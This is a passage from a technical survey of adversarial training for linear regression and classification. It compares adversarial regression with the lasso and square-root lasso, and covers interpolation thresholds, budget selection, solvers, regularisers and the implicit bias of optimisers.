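The first part is the ordinary least-squares gradient with a larger learning rate, and the second is the gradient of a ridge penalty. Both coefficients change during training, and for a given ε they depend only on the ratio ‖w‖₂/√S. Sabelli identifies this ratio as governing the dynamics and proves that, up to constants independent of d, the risk evolves like that of ordinary least squares with an adaptive learning rate and an adaptive ridge penalty.

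If the ratio converges, the weights converge to a ridge regression solution. The 2020 regression example agrees with this. When the weights are 0.52θ and ε = 0.5, the two coefficients are 1.19 and 1.10, so the effective ridge coefficient is 1.10/1.19, or 0.93. With unlimited data, ridge regression with this coefficient multiplies θ by 1/(1 + 0.93), which also gives 0.52θ.

The attack also makes the learning rate harder to choose. In ordinary least squares without label noise, every example has zero error at the true weights, so a small constant learning rate can bring the weights steadily closer to them. Under attack, individual examples still have nonzero gradients at the best weights, so a constant learning rate keeps moving the weights away from them. Sabelli proves that no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the minimiser.

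Two idealised schedules vary the learning rate during training. The Polyak step size is chosen to reduce the distance to the best weights as much as possible, while exact line search is chosen to reduce the immediate adversarial risk as much as possible. Line search can do worse, mainly when inputs have unequal variances or when the current effective ridge penalty differs from the one at the optimum.

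### How much depends on Gaussian data

The adversary shifts the margin by exactly ε‖w‖₁ for any data. The next steps rely on Gaussian data to replace the data matrix with two random vectors and give the margins of new data points a Gaussian form. Taheri and colleagues conjecture that their formulas are universal, meaning they also hold for sub-Gaussian data, whose extreme values are about as rare as a Gaussian variable's or rarer. Several groups had studied universality for ordinary training, but Taheri and colleagues left a proof for adversarial training to future work.

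Their evidence is a simulation in which they replaced the Gaussian noise in the mixture model with independent noise of +1 or −1 in each input, and used l-infinity training and test budgets of 1/√d. The simulated errors agreed with the Gaussian formulas.

The central limit theorem makes this plausible. A margin is a sum of contributions from many inputs, which is nearly Gaussian if no contribution dominates. Suppose every input has a class mean of 0.3 and noise of ±1. A classifier that uses one input has a true error of 50%, while the Gaussian formula gives 38%. With 25 equally weighted inputs, the true error is 5.4% and the formula gives 6.7%, and the gap continues to shrink as the number of inputs grows.

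But independent ±1 noise is an easy test. In photographs, a shared factor such as contrast can scale all the pixels at once. The margins are then a mixture of narrow and wide distributions, and adding more pixels doesn't make them Gaussian. The margins may also be non-Gaussian when the weights are very sparse, because a few inputs then determine the margin. Finally, the correlated version of Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi's theorem requires two classes of the same shape, with means along a principal direction of the noise, and real classes may not meet these conditions.

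The close fits at 200, 400 and 1,000 inputs therefore address only the concern that the limit of infinite d might be too far from practice. Those fits used data generated from the models being analysed. Tanner and colleagues also tried different defences on real images from CIFAR-10 and from FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images. They saw behaviour similar to that of their block model, and found that a uniform defence and one that protects each direction in inverse proportion to its variance were both effective. These results support the qualitative account of fragile features, but not the exact error rates.

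## 2022–2025: adversarial regression compared with the lasso

The closed form for the squared loss holds for any data, Gaussian or not, so adversarial training can serve as an ordinary regression method even without an attacker. The natural comparison is with the lasso, which also penalises the l1 norm and has its own interpretation as robust optimisation. Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022), in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, observed that l-infinity training sets some weights to exactly zero, as the lasso does, and could find no clear statement of this in the literature. Later papers worked out how similar the two methods are. The main practical difference is that a good lasso coefficient depends on how noisy the targets are, while a good ε does not.

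### Expanding the robust squared loss

Let rᵢ = yᵢ − w·xᵢ be the residual of example i. The average worst-case loss is the mean of (|rᵢ| + ε‖w‖₁)², and multiplying out the square gives

mean of rᵢ² + 2ε‖w‖₁ × mean of |rᵢ| + ε²‖w‖₁²

Suppose two examples have residuals 1 and −2, with ‖w‖₁ = 4.5 and ε = 0.1 as before. The three terms are 2.5, 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 and 0.2025, which add to 4.0525. Computing the worst case directly gives the same number, since (1.45² + 2.45²)/2 = 4.0525.

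The lasso minimises the mean of rᵢ² plus λ‖w‖₁, with λ fixed in advance. In the expansion, the coefficient of ‖w‖₁ in the middle term is 2ε times the mean absolute residual, or 0.3 in the example. The penalty is therefore stronger when the targets are noisier, as in Zuo's analysis of the logistic loss. The last term matters less when ε is small.

Changing the units of the targets requires a new λ in the lasso but no change to the perturbation radius in adversarial regression. Switching from kilograms to grams makes every target 1,000 times as large. If the weights are also multiplied by 1,000, every residual and ‖w‖₁ become 1,000 times as large. All three terms of the adversarial objective then grow by a factor of a million, so the best weights are the old ones multiplied by 1,000. In the lasso objective, the squared residuals grow by a factor of a million but the penalty grows only by a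 factor of 1,000, so λ has to be 1,000 times larger to give the same model.

### When the solutions coincide

Adversarial training is not simply the lasso with a particular λ, because the mean absolute residual depends on w. The exception is a case in which Ribeiro and colleagues, in their 2023 paper, assume that all targets are positive and that each input variable has mean zero over the training set. If the weights are small enough that no prediction exceeds its target, every residual is nonnegative, and the mean absolute residual equals the mean of the targets. The middle term is then an l1 penalty with a constant coefficient, and the solution is also a lasso solution for some λ. With an l2 attack, the same argument leads to ridge regression.

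They compared the methods on a standard dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten measurements each, tracing how each weight changed as the penalty grew. The curves for the lasso and for l-infinity training were almost indistinguishable, even where the condition on the predictions failed. They argued that this happens because, for symmetric inputs with mean zero, the average product of an input and the residual's sign approaches zero in large samples. This argument assumes that the signs are unrelated to the inputs, which isn't quite right, because shrinking the weights leaves some of the signal in the residuals.

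With unlimited Gaussian data, the mean absolute residual is 0.80 times the root mean squared residual. The adversarial objective therefore depends on w only through the mean squared residual and ‖w‖₁, and it increases with both. At any minimiser, neither quantity can be reduced without increasing the other, and every w with this property is a lasso solution for some λ.

The two methods also agree that a strong enough penalty removes every weight. The adversarial solution is zero exactly when

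ε ≥ ‖Xᵀy‖∞/‖y‖₁

where X has the inputs as its rows and y is the vector of targets. For other attacks, the attack's own norm replaces the l-infinity norm in the numerator. This makes l2 training differ visibly from ridge regression, which shrinks weights gradually and never quite to zero. On the diabetes data, all the weights under l2 training collapsed to zero at an ε of about 0.3.

### Exact fits at a positive budget

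When there are more inputs than examples, many weight vectors usually fit the training data exactly. The one with the smallest l1 norm is called the minimum-l1-norm interpolator. The lasso approaches it as λ goes to zero, but some training error remains at any positive λ. Adversarial training reaches it at a positive ε and gives the same solution for every smaller positive ε.

The middle term of the expansion causes this because it penalises absolute residuals. The kink in |rᵢ| can hold a residual at exactly zero, just as the kink in |wⱼ| can hold a weight there. For a single example with target 1, the square root of the worst-case loss is |1 − w·x| + ε‖w‖₁. Putting weight on the input with the largest absolute value raises the prediction with the smallest increase in ‖w‖₁. Until the fit is exact, each unit added to the prediction reduces the residual by 1 and increases the penalty by ε/‖x‖∞.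 The optimal fit is therefore exact if ε is below ‖x‖∞, and the weights stay at zero if ε is above it. The lasso's prediction would be 1 − λ/(2‖x‖∞), which approaches 1 only as λ approaches 0.

With more examples, the threshold depends on how expensive each one is to fit. Let αᵢ be the rate at which the smallest possible ‖w‖₁ rises with the target yᵢ. These rates solve a linear program: maximise α·y subject to ‖Xᵀα‖∞ ≤ 1. Accepting a small error t on example i lets ‖w‖₁ fall by |αᵢ|t. The middle term then rises by 2ε‖w‖₁t/n, while the last term falls by 2ε²‖w‖₁|αᵢ|t. The error isn't worth accepting on any example as long as

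ε ≤ 1/(n × largest |αᵢ|)

Ribeiro and colleagues prove that this is the exact threshold if the rows of X are linearly independent. For example, suppose the inputs are (2, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and both targets are 2. The interpolator is (1, 2, 0), with an l1 norm of 3. Raising the first target by one unit adds 0.5 to the norm and raising the second adds 1, so the threshold is 1/(2 × 1) = 0.5.

The 2022 paper had shown only that some positive threshold exists. It also claimed, wrongly, that training interpolates whenever ε is below the smallest nonzero absolute value in X. For inputs (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1.01) with targets 0 and 1, this would mean that training interpolates at ε = 0.5. These inputs are nearly identical, so any exact fit needs an l1 norm of at least 200. Its worst-case loss at that ε is at least 10,000, while zero weights have a loss of only 0.5. The 2023 formula gives a threshold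 of 0.0025 for this example.

Simulations confirmed the 2023 threshold on five kinds of data, including wheat genomes. With 60 examples and 200 Gaussian inputs, for instance, the training error of adversarial regression dropped abruptly to zero at the predicted ε, while the lasso's fell smoothly.

On new data, an l-infinity attack with budget ε′ raises the root mean squared error by at most ε′‖w‖₁. The minimum-l1-norm interpolator has the smallest ‖w‖₁ of all exact fits, so this bound is smallest for it. In the experiments with 60 examples, it became more robust as inputs were added. The minimum-l2-norm interpolator has no such protection, because its l1 norm can be √d times as large as its l2 norm.

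### Choosing ε without knowing the noise

Now suppose the targets come from a true linear model, y = Xθ + e, where the entries of e are independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. A sensible penalty should be just strong enough to ignore the noise. If the targets were nothing but noise, all the weights should be zero, and by the condition above that requires ε ≥ ‖Xᵀe‖∞/‖e‖₁. Doubling the noise doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so σ cancels. If the inputs have a typical size of M and aren't strongly correlated, the ratio is about

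1.8 M √(log d / n)

The lasso's corresponding condition is λ ≥ 2‖Xᵀe‖∞/n, and this lower bound is proportional to σ. In practice σ is usually unknown, so people choose λ by cross-validation.

Ribeiro and colleagues turn this into a guarantee for the prediction error, meaning the average squared difference between the model's predictions and those of the true weights on the training inputs. If ε is more than three times ‖Xᵀe‖∞/‖e‖₁, the prediction error is at most

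8ε‖θ‖₁ (mean of |eᵢ| + 10ε‖θ‖₁)

For the lasso with λ above 3‖Xᵀe‖∞/n, the bound is 8λ‖θ‖₁. If ε is of order M√(log d/n) and λ is of order Mσ√(log d/n), the adversarial regression and lasso bounds are both of order Mσ‖θ‖₁√(log d/n) for large n. Neither bound requires any condition on how the inputs are correlated.

The adversarial bound has a second term, 80ε²‖θ‖₁², that doesn't shrink as the noise does. This term may be there only because the proof is loose. With no noise and a single input variable, for example, training recovers the true weight exactly whenever ε is below the average |x|, because the kink in the loss keeps the residuals at zero.

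An ε chosen this way does not lead to interpolation when n is large. An interpolator reproduces the noise, so its prediction error is about σ² for any n. The bound falls towards zero as n grows, so an interpolator can't satisfy it once n is large enough.

The square-root lasso, which Alexandre Belloni, Victor Chernozhukov and Lie Wang proposed in 2011, already had this independence from the noise because its objective also scales correctly with the targets. Adversarial training adds a concrete meaning for the tuning parameter, which is the largest error one expects in any single input.

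### The default budget on real data

The theorem's factor of 3 proved too large in practice. In their 2023 experiments on wheat, Ribeiro and colleagues drew a random Gaussian vector z in place of the unknown noise and set ε to 0.5 times ‖Xᵀz‖∞/‖z‖₁, having chosen the 0.5 by trial. The results were comparable to those of a cross-validated lasso. Their later paper on solvers drops the hand-picked factor and sets ε to the 95th percentile of the ratio over many simulated vectors. If the targets were pure Gaussian noise, this ε would give all-zero weights about 95% of the time.

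Ribeiro and colleagues tested the default on seven smaller datasets. The table shows the share of variance explained (R²), first on unchanged test data and then under an attack that changes each input by up to 0.2. A negative value means the model did worse than always predicting the mean.

| Dataset | Adversarial, no attack | Lasso, no attack | Adversarial, attacked | Lasso, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
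| Abalone | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.18 | −0.37 |
| Diabetes | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Diamonds | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| House sales | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Pollution | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| US crime | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Wine | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

On unchanged data, the cross-validated lasso was always as accurate as adversarial regression with the default ε, or slightly more accurate. The default ε avoids cross-validation with little loss of accuracy, and the resulting model holds up better under attack. A lasso with the default λ from the software library scikit-learn explained none of the variance on any of the seven datasets, which shows that a fixed λ means little without reference to the scale of the targets.

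On the wheat data, which has 55,067 genetic inputs for 504 lines, adversarial training had an R² of 0.35 and the cross-validated lasso had 0.38. The difference is well within the uncertainty of either figure. The authors consider the method most useful in genetics. Cross-validation is unreliable on small samples and often makes the lasso keep too many variables.

### Faster rates for sparse targets

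The bounds so far fall as 1/√n. The lasso is known to achieve a faster rate when only a few of the true weights are nonzero, and *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression* (Xie and Huo, 2024) proves that adversarial training does too.

Some assumption about the inputs is unavoidable. With more inputs than examples, there are always nonzero vectors v with Xv = 0, and the data can't distinguish the weights θ from θ + v. The restricted eigenvalue condition rules this out for vectors concentrated on a few coordinates. For some γ > 0 it requires

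‖Xv‖₂/√n ≥ γ‖v‖₂

for every v whose l1 norm outside some set of s coordinates is at most three times its l1 norm inside that set. Independent random inputs usually satisfy the condition if n is large enough, while strongly correlated inputs may violate it.

If at most s true weights are nonzero and ε is a suitable multiple of √(log d/n), the prediction error is of order

s log d / n

The lasso has the same rate, and no method can improve on it for all sparse targets by more than a logarithmic factor. Doubling the sample size now halves the bound instead of reducing it by 29%.

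The constants are less favourable. The theorem multiplies the rate by the larger of two terms, one proportional to the noise variance σ² and the other equal to 164‖θ‖₂², while the lasso's bound is proportional to σ² alone. With γ near 1, the noise term is larger only if σ is more than about five times ‖θ‖₂, so in most applications the adversarial bound wouldn't improve as the noise fell. The theorem also sets ε to between 5 and 6 times √(log d/n). For 400 examples and 500 inputs of typical size 1, ε is about 0.7, far larger than the values used in practice.

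Xie and Huo checked the rate in simulations with 500 inputs, eight of which had nonzero weights. They varied the number of examples, n, from 50 to 400 and set ε proportional to 1/√n. The error fell roughly as 1/n.

### Inputs that come in groups

Inputs often belong together. Genes act in pathways, and a categorical variable such as region becomes several yes-or-no inputs. Xie and Huo adapt the attack to such groups by limiting the Euclidean length of the perturbation within each group separately. The dual norm combines the l-infinity and l2 cases: the shifts add up across groups, and Cauchy–Schwarz applies within each. With the same budget ε for every group, the largest shift is

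ε × (sum over groups of the l2 norm of that group's weights)

This norm tends to remove whole groups of weights at once. Suppose there are L groups, and the nonzero true weights lie in g of them, which contain k inputs in total. Under a group version of the restricted eigenvalue condition, and with uncorrelated inputs of equal size inside each group, the error is of order

(k + g log L)/n

In the simulations there were 125 groups of four, and the eight nonzero weights filled exactly two groups. Leaving out constants, the group rate is 8 + 2 log 125, or about 18, compared with 8 log 500, or about 50, for the ordinary attack. Group training did have lower error, but this arrangement is the most favourable possible for it. If the eight weights were in eight different groups, the group rate would be 32 + 8 log 125, or about 71, and the ordinary attack would have the better bound.

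### Solving the problem by repeated ridge regression

For classification, a single extra variable in place of ε‖w‖₁ makes the objective smooth, as described earlier. This doesn't work for the squared loss, which has kinks in the residuals as well. Ribeiro and colleagues instead introduce extra variables that turn every absolute value into a square. For positive numbers a₀, …, a_d,

(a₀ + … + a_d)² = min of a₀²/η₀ + … + a_d²/η_d

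over positive η₀, …, η_d that sum to 1. The minimum is at η_t = a_t/(a₀ + … + a_d). They apply this to each example with a₀ = |rᵢ| and aⱼ = ε|wⱼ|. For fixed η the objective contains only squares of residuals and squares of weights, so it is a ridge regression with a separate weight on each example and a separate penalty on each coefficient. (The paper prints ε in front of the squared weights where the algebra gives ε².)

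The algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. Solve the weighted ridge regression for w.
2. Recompute the example weights, (|rᵢ| + ε‖w‖₁)/|rᵢ|, and the penalty on each wⱼ², which is ε/|wⱼ| times the sum of the worst-case absolute residuals.

For residuals of 1 and −2 and a shift of 0.45, the example weights are 1.45 and about 1.23. Well-fitted examples get more weight, which pushes their residuals further towards zero. Small coefficients get a larger penalty, which also pushes them towards zero. A tiny constant prevents division by zero. The problem is jointly convex in w and η, so alternating between updating the two converges to the global minimum.

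Each ridge regression takes about n²d + n³ operations when d exceeds n, so the cubic term involves only the smaller dimension. When n and d are both large, the conjugate gradient method is used to solve each ridge regression approximately. In one test, the conjugate gradient version came within 10⁻¹⁰ of the optimum in 100 iterations, while gradient descent on the closed form was still 10⁻⁶ away after 10,000.

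| Inputs | General solver | Commercial solver | Repeated ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.1 s | 5.8 s | 1.1 s |
| 10,000 | 141 s | 31.6 s | 12.9 s |
| 30,000 | 165 s | 100 s | 41.9 s |

The advantage in these rows is moderate, between about 2.5 and 11 times. The gap on the full wheat data, mentioned earlier, was far larger. The general solver needed under three minutes for 30,000 inputs, so its failure to finish all 55,067 within a day was probably due more to convergence than to the time each step took.

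### Between the square-root lasso and adversarial training

By 2025 the theory for adversarial training closely resembled that for the square-root lasso. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026) explain why in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*. They study the Wasserstein adversaries described earlier, capping the average p-th power of the distance moved, for p from 2, which gives the square-root lasso, to infinity, which gives adversarial training.

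Their main theorem is that, for every p from 2 upwards, such an adversary can do no more damage than one who simply gives each example its own budget tᵢ. The worst-case loss is the largest value of

mean of (|rᵢ| + tᵢ‖w‖₁)², where the mean of tᵢ^p is at most ε^p

For infinite p, every tᵢ equals ε. For p = 2, the budgets that maximize the loss are proportional to the absolute residuals. With residuals 1 and −2 and ε = 0.1, these budgets are about 0.063 and 0.126, and the loss is 4.126, compared with 4.0525 for infinite p.

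From this formula they derive, for the whole family at once, the 1/√n rate, the faster 1/n rate for sparse targets and the independence of ε from the noise level. The threshold for exact fits also carries over, with one correction: when the rates αᵢ aren't unique, it is computed from the solution whose largest entry is smallest. The threshold is the same for every p above 2 and at least as high for the square-root lasso, where it is 1/(√n‖α‖₂). In the example with two inputs above, the square-root lasso's threshold is 0.63 instead of 0.5. So fitting the data exactly at a positive budget, one of the surprises of 2022, is not unique to adversarial training.

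In simulations with p = 2, 3, 6 and infinity, the errors were nearly the same. Stefansson and colleagues point out that they have only upper bounds, and that the methods might still perform differently on some dataset. They also extend the repeated ridge regressions to the whole family by updating the budgets tᵢ in each round. This extension weakens an earlier argument for adversarial training, which was that it had a fast specialised solver and the square-root lasso did not.

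Researchers have begun to use adversarial regression within other methods. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) uses only some of the inputs to find the few directions along which a dataset varies most, and one step of its solver runs a separate adversarial regression for each direction.

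## 2024–2026: which regulariser suits an l-infinity attack

Adversarial regression and the lasso give similar models because both penalise the l1 norm. In classification, whether it helps to add an l1 regulariser to a loss that already contains ε‖w‖₁ depends on the amount of data, the strength of the attack and how the true weights are spread over the inputs. Without an added regulariser, the training algorithm itself is still biased towards solutions that are small in a particular norm.

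### One l1 term inside the loss and one outside

In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues compare penalties with different exponents r. With an l-infinity attack, the training problem is

minimise over w: Σᵢ g(yᵢ w·xᵢ − ε‖w‖₁/√d) + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|^r

where r = 1 gives the lasso penalty and r = 2 the ridge penalty. The inputs are independent standard Gaussian variables, and the label depends on θ·x. The theory allows noisy labels, but the l-infinity experiments use the logistic loss and labels without noise. The sample ratio n/d is fixed, and the adversary may change each input by ε/√d, as in the exact analysis of 2020.

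That analysis found that each trained weight is the result of soft-thresholding a noisy copy of the true weight. The noise has size β√(d/n) and the threshold is εγ, where d is the number of inputs, n is the number of training examples, β is the root mean square slope of the loss and γ is its average slope. With few examples, the threshold is far too low to remove the noise. If all the examples have similar worst-case margins, β and γ are nearly equal. The noise is then about 50 times the threshold when ε = 0.2 and there are 100 times as many inputs as examples.

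Vilucchio and colleagues obtain the same kind of one-dimensional problem for each weight, with the penalty λ|wⱼ|^r added to the adversary's l1 term. For r = 1 the two terms merge and λ raises the threshold, so the user can set the threshold separately from the adversary's budget. For r = 2 the penalty divides every thresholded weight by the same constant, so it can affect the direction of w only through the slopes of the loss.

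A second reason to add one is that the inner l1 term fades once the model fits the training data with large worst-case margins. If the data are robustly separable and λ is tiny, training settles on the direction of the w with the smallest Σⱼ|wⱼ|^r among those that satisfy

yᵢ w·xᵢ − ε‖w‖₁/√d ≥ 1 for every i

For r = 1, dividing by ‖w‖₁ gives

yᵢ w·xᵢ/‖w‖₁ ≥ 1/‖w‖₁ + ε/√d

The left side is the l-infinity distance from example i to the decision boundary, and minimising ‖w‖₁ maximises the smallest such distance. As with the l2 attack earlier, ε only adds a constant, so the best direction is the same for every ε that leaves the data separable, including zero. In this limit, the l1 regulariser makes the attack during training redundant, but the attack cannot replace the regulariser.

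### What decides the boundary error

Like Tanner and colleagues, Vilucchio and colleagues split robust error into standard error and boundary error (correct predictions that an attack can flip). For labels without noise, standard error is the angle between w and θ divided by 180 degrees. Boundary error also depends on how evenly the weights are spread, which we can measure by

s = ‖w‖₁/(√d‖w‖₂)

By the earlier norm ratios, it is 1 for weights of equal size, about 0.80 for Gaussian weights, and √(k/d) when k weights have equal size and the rest are zero. With w scaled to length 1, the adversary can lower every margin by εs, so the boundary error is the probability that the scaled margin lies between 0 and εs.

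The table gives the boundary error at ε = 0.2 for two angles. At 90 degrees the classifier has learned nothing and has a standard error of 50%. At 37 degrees its standard error is 20.6%.

| Weights | s | Boundary error at 90° | Boundary error at 37° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, on all inputs | 0.80 | 6.3% | 6.9% |
| Equal, on 10% of inputs | 0.32 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Equal, on 1% of inputs | 0.10 | 0.8% | 0.8% |

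The angle makes little difference to the boundary error here. The boundary error is slightly larger at the smaller angle because a more accurate classifier has more correct answers that an attack can change. Concentrating the weights reduces this error almost in proportion to s. But if the true weights are spread over all the inputs, a concentrated w can't point closely in their direction, so the regulariser trades boundary error against error on unperturbed inputs.

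### Scarce data and strong attacks

For ε = 0.2, Vilucchio and colleagues compared r = 1, 2 and 3 over a range of sample ratios n/d, choosing the best λ for each curve. They checked the theoretical curves against simulations with d = 1000, averaged over 10 random datasets. At that dimension, the adversary can change each input, which has a standard deviation of 1, by at most 0.0063. When n/d was small, r = 1 gave the lowest robust error because its boundary error was lower. As n/d approached zero, the boundary error vanished for r = 1 but not for r = 2 or 3.

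Their explanation of this limit isn't a full proof, because they assume that the summary quantities in the theory scale as powers of n/d and read the exponents off numerical solutions. A counting argument supports the result for r = 1. Among all weight vectors that give the same outputs on the training examples, l1-regularised training picks one with the smallest l1 norm, and at most n of its weights need to be nonzero. So s is at most √(n/d), and the boundary error is at most about 0.80ε√(n/d). With 100 inputs per example and ε = 0.2, this bound is 1.6%. For r = 2, the noise is much larger than the threshold, the weights look Gaussian, and the boundary error approaches the 6.3% in the table.

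This advantage matters little as n/d goes to zero. Standard error then approaches 50% for every regulariser, so robust error is about 50% for r = 1 and about 56% for r = 2. A classifier that always outputs +1 also achieves 50%. The comparison matters more at moderate sample ratios, where the model has learned something. A map of the difference between r = 2 and r = 1 over many values of ε and n/d, with λ tuned separately for each, shows that the l1 regulariser does better where ε is large and n/d is small.

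The penalty's exponent r can also lie between 1 and 2. At n/d = 1, Vilucchio and colleagues tried 50 values of r for each of ten attack strengths ε. The best r moved smoothly from 2 towards 1 as ε grew, so for intermediate attacks a penalty such as Σⱼ|wⱼ|^1.5 can beat both the ridge and the lasso. At n/d = 0.1, the best r followed the same pattern whether λ was tuned or fixed at 10⁻⁴, so tuning λ did not cause the shift.

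They repeated the analysis for attacks in other norms. Against an l2 attack the best exponent approached 2 as ε grew, and against an l3/2 attack it approached 3, the exponent of the dual norm. Sparse weights help against an l-infinity attack because its dual norm is the l1 norm, but strong attacks in other norms do not always favour them.

### A bound that singles out the dual norm

The exact equations have no closed-form solution, so it's hard to see from them why one regulariser wins. Vilucchio and colleagues therefore add a bound on the difference between robust error on the training set and on new data. It holds for any distribution of the data. Like the bounds of Awasthi and colleagues, it has a standard term and an attack term, which up to a constant factor is

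(ε/(2√n)) × the largest dual norm of w that the regulariser allows

A regulariser that keeps the dual norm small should therefore generalise better under strong attacks. The proof assumes that the regulariser is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards at least as fast as some parabola. The l1 norm isn't strongly convex, but the earlier bounds of Awasthi and colleagues cover that case.

The new bound is most useful for attacks that find some inputs easier to change than others. Suppose the attack must satisfy √(Σⱼ aⱼδⱼ²) ≤ ε, so that a small aⱼ makes input j cheap to change, and the regulariser limits Σⱼ bⱼwⱼ² to W². The dual norm of the attack is √(Σⱼ wⱼ²/aⱼ). It is largest when all the weight is on the input with the smallest product aⱼbⱼ, and the attack term becomes

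(εW/(2√n)) × the largest value of 1/√(aⱼbⱼ)

If the average bⱼ is fixed, the best choice is bⱼ proportional to 1/aⱼ, which penalises weights most on the inputs that are easiest to attack.

Vilucchio and colleagues tested this with two equal blocks of inputs, one with aⱼ = 1 and the other with aⱼ = 2.5. Setting bⱼ proportional to 1/aⱼ makes the attack term 0.84 times its value under a plain ridge penalty, while setting bⱼ proportional to aⱼ makes it 1.32 times that value. In their calculations and simulations, the first choice had the lowest robust error, and the gap between the methods widened as ε grew.

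### When the l1 norm is the wrong choice

Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, show that the l1 norm is not always the best choice even against an l-infinity attack. They assume that the true weights θ classify every example correctly under every allowed attack, now with a plain budget of ε per input. Training returns weights that make the smallest worst-case margin as large as possible for a given l1 or l2 norm. With high probability the robust error on new data is then at most A/(2√n), plus a small term that is the same for both norms, where

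- A = ‖θ‖₁(√(2 log(2d)) max ‖xᵢ‖∞ + ε) for the l1 norm;
- A = ‖θ‖₂(max ‖xᵢ‖₂ + ε√d) for the l2 norm.

To compare the two, suppose θ and x each have 10,000 entries, and every nonzero entry is 1 or −1. A dense vector has no zero entries, and a sparse one has only 100 nonzero entries.

| True weights | Inputs | A for l1 | A for l2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | 44,500 + 10,000ε | 10,000 + 10,000ε |
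| Sparse | Dense | 445 + 100ε | 1,000 + 1,000ε |
| Dense | Sparse | 44,500 + 10,000ε | 1,000 + 10,000ε |
| Sparse | Sparse | 445 + 100ε | 100 + 1,000ε |

The coefficient of ε is never larger for the l1 norm than for the l2 norm, but it is smaller only when the true weights are sparse. If both the weights and the inputs are sparse, the l2 norm has the better bound without an attack, and the l1 norm has the better bound above ε = 0.38. Tsilivis and colleagues regard this as the clearest example of the downside of robustness, because the two bounds differ only by a logarithmic factor without an attack.

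When the weights are dense and the inputs are sparse, the l2 norm has the better bound at any attack budget ε. The assumption that θ resists the attack makes this advantage larger than the coefficients suggest. The margin of θ on such an input is at most 100, and an attack lowers it by 10,000ε, so θ can resist only if ε is at most 0.01. The attack therefore adds at most 100 to either bound.

These are upper bounds with loose constants. Even the smallest value in the table, 100, gives a bound below 1 only with more than 2,500 examples. The bounds also don't explain the results of Vilucchio and colleagues, who found that r = 2 was best without an attack, as expected for dense true weights, but r = 1 was better under strong attacks. According to the table, the l1 norm should have no advantage when both weights and inputs are dense. One difference is that the Gaussian inputs in their study often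 lie close to the true boundary, so θ itself makes errors under attack, which violates the assumption behind the table.

### The norm that an optimiser prefers

On separable data, when a model is trained on the logistic loss without a regulariser, its weights converge only in direction. Many directions classify the training set perfectly, and the algorithm determines which one training reaches. Researchers call an algorithm's tendency towards a particular direction its implicit bias.

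Without an attack, ordinary gradient descent converges to the direction with the largest margin for a given l2 norm. Gradient descent belongs to a family called steepest descent. Each method in the family fixes a norm and takes the step of a given size in that norm that lowers the loss fastest. Choosing this step is the adversary's problem from the closed-form derivation, with the change in the weights in place of the perturbation and the negative gradient in place of the weights. In the l2 norm, the best step is proportional to the negative gradient. In the l1 norm, it changes only the weight with the largest gradient component, which is called coordinate descent. In the l-infinity norm, it changes every weight by the same amount, which one might call sign descent.

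Tsilivis and colleagues prove that, under adversarial training on robustly separable data, steepest descent in the lr norm approaches the direction of the solution with the smallest lr norm that classifies the training set robustly. The result holds for the exponential loss e^(−m), where m is the margin, in the limit of infinitely small steps. They say this is to be expected, because without an attack steepest descent approaches the direction of the smallest-norm solution that classifies the training set correctly.

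A single training example, x = (2, 1) with label +1, shows the effect. The last column of the table gives the l-infinity distance from x to the decision boundary, which is the size of the smallest perturbation that can flip the prediction.

| Training method | Direction of w | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Sign descent, no attack | (1, 1) | 1.50 |
| Gradient descent, no attack | (2, 1) | 1.67 |
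| Gradient descent, ε = 0.5 | (3, 1) | 1.75 |
| Gradient descent, ε = 0.9 | (11, 1) | 1.92 |
| Coordinate descent, with or without these attacks | (1, 0) | 2 |

Under attack, gradient descent repeatedly adds multiples of (2 − ε, 1 − ε) to the weights, so a larger attack budget ε makes the first weight more dominant. Adversarial training with gradient descent still moves the weights only partway towards the most robust direction. Coordinate descent reaches that direction without the attack, as expected from the calculation for the l1 regulariser.

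Tsilivis and colleagues call the harm from such a mismatch the "price of implicit bias". They trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data and measured the gap between training and test accuracy. Gradient descent and coordinate descent generalised similarly without an attack. Under an l-infinity attack, the implicit bias of gradient descent hurt robust generalisation, while that of coordinate descent helped it.

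The way a model is parameterised can also affect how well it generalises under attack. A diagonal linear network replaces each weight wⱼ by aⱼ² − bⱼ² and trains aⱼ and bⱼ. It can represent the same classifiers as an ordinary linear model, but the smallest value of aⱼ² + bⱼ² for a given wⱼ is |wⱼ|, so keeping the parameters small in l2 norm keeps the weights small in l1 norm. In the same experiment, gradient descent on this network generalised about as well as coordinate descent on the ordinary model. Tsilivis and colleagues also report that in deep image classifiers the choice of algorithm affected robustness more as the attack grew, which is consistent with the linear theory but doesn't show that the same norms are responsible.

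According to the table of bounds, however, gradient descent's bias towards a small l2 norm is an advantage even under an l-infinity attack if the true weights are dense and the inputs are sparse. Maximising the distance to the decision boundary on the training set also doesn't guarantee the lowest robust error on new data.

### Gradient descent with large steps

In 2020, Li, Fang, Xu and Zhao published the first result on the implicit bias of adversarial gradient descent with an l-infinity attack. They proved that on robustly separable data the weights approach the robust maximum-margin direction, which is the direction of the robust support vector machine. Feng and Paudice point out that this proof requires a step size that shrinks exponentially with √d. For d = 784 inputs, e^(−√d) is about 10⁻¹², far smaller than the step sizes used in practice.

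Feng and Paudice remove this restriction. They study gradient descent on the adversarial logistic loss, using all the training examples at every step. They assume only that the data are robustly separable, and prove that every constant step size leads to the same robust maximum-margin direction. After t steps, the distance between that direction and the direction of the weights is at most a constant times

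log(log t)/log t

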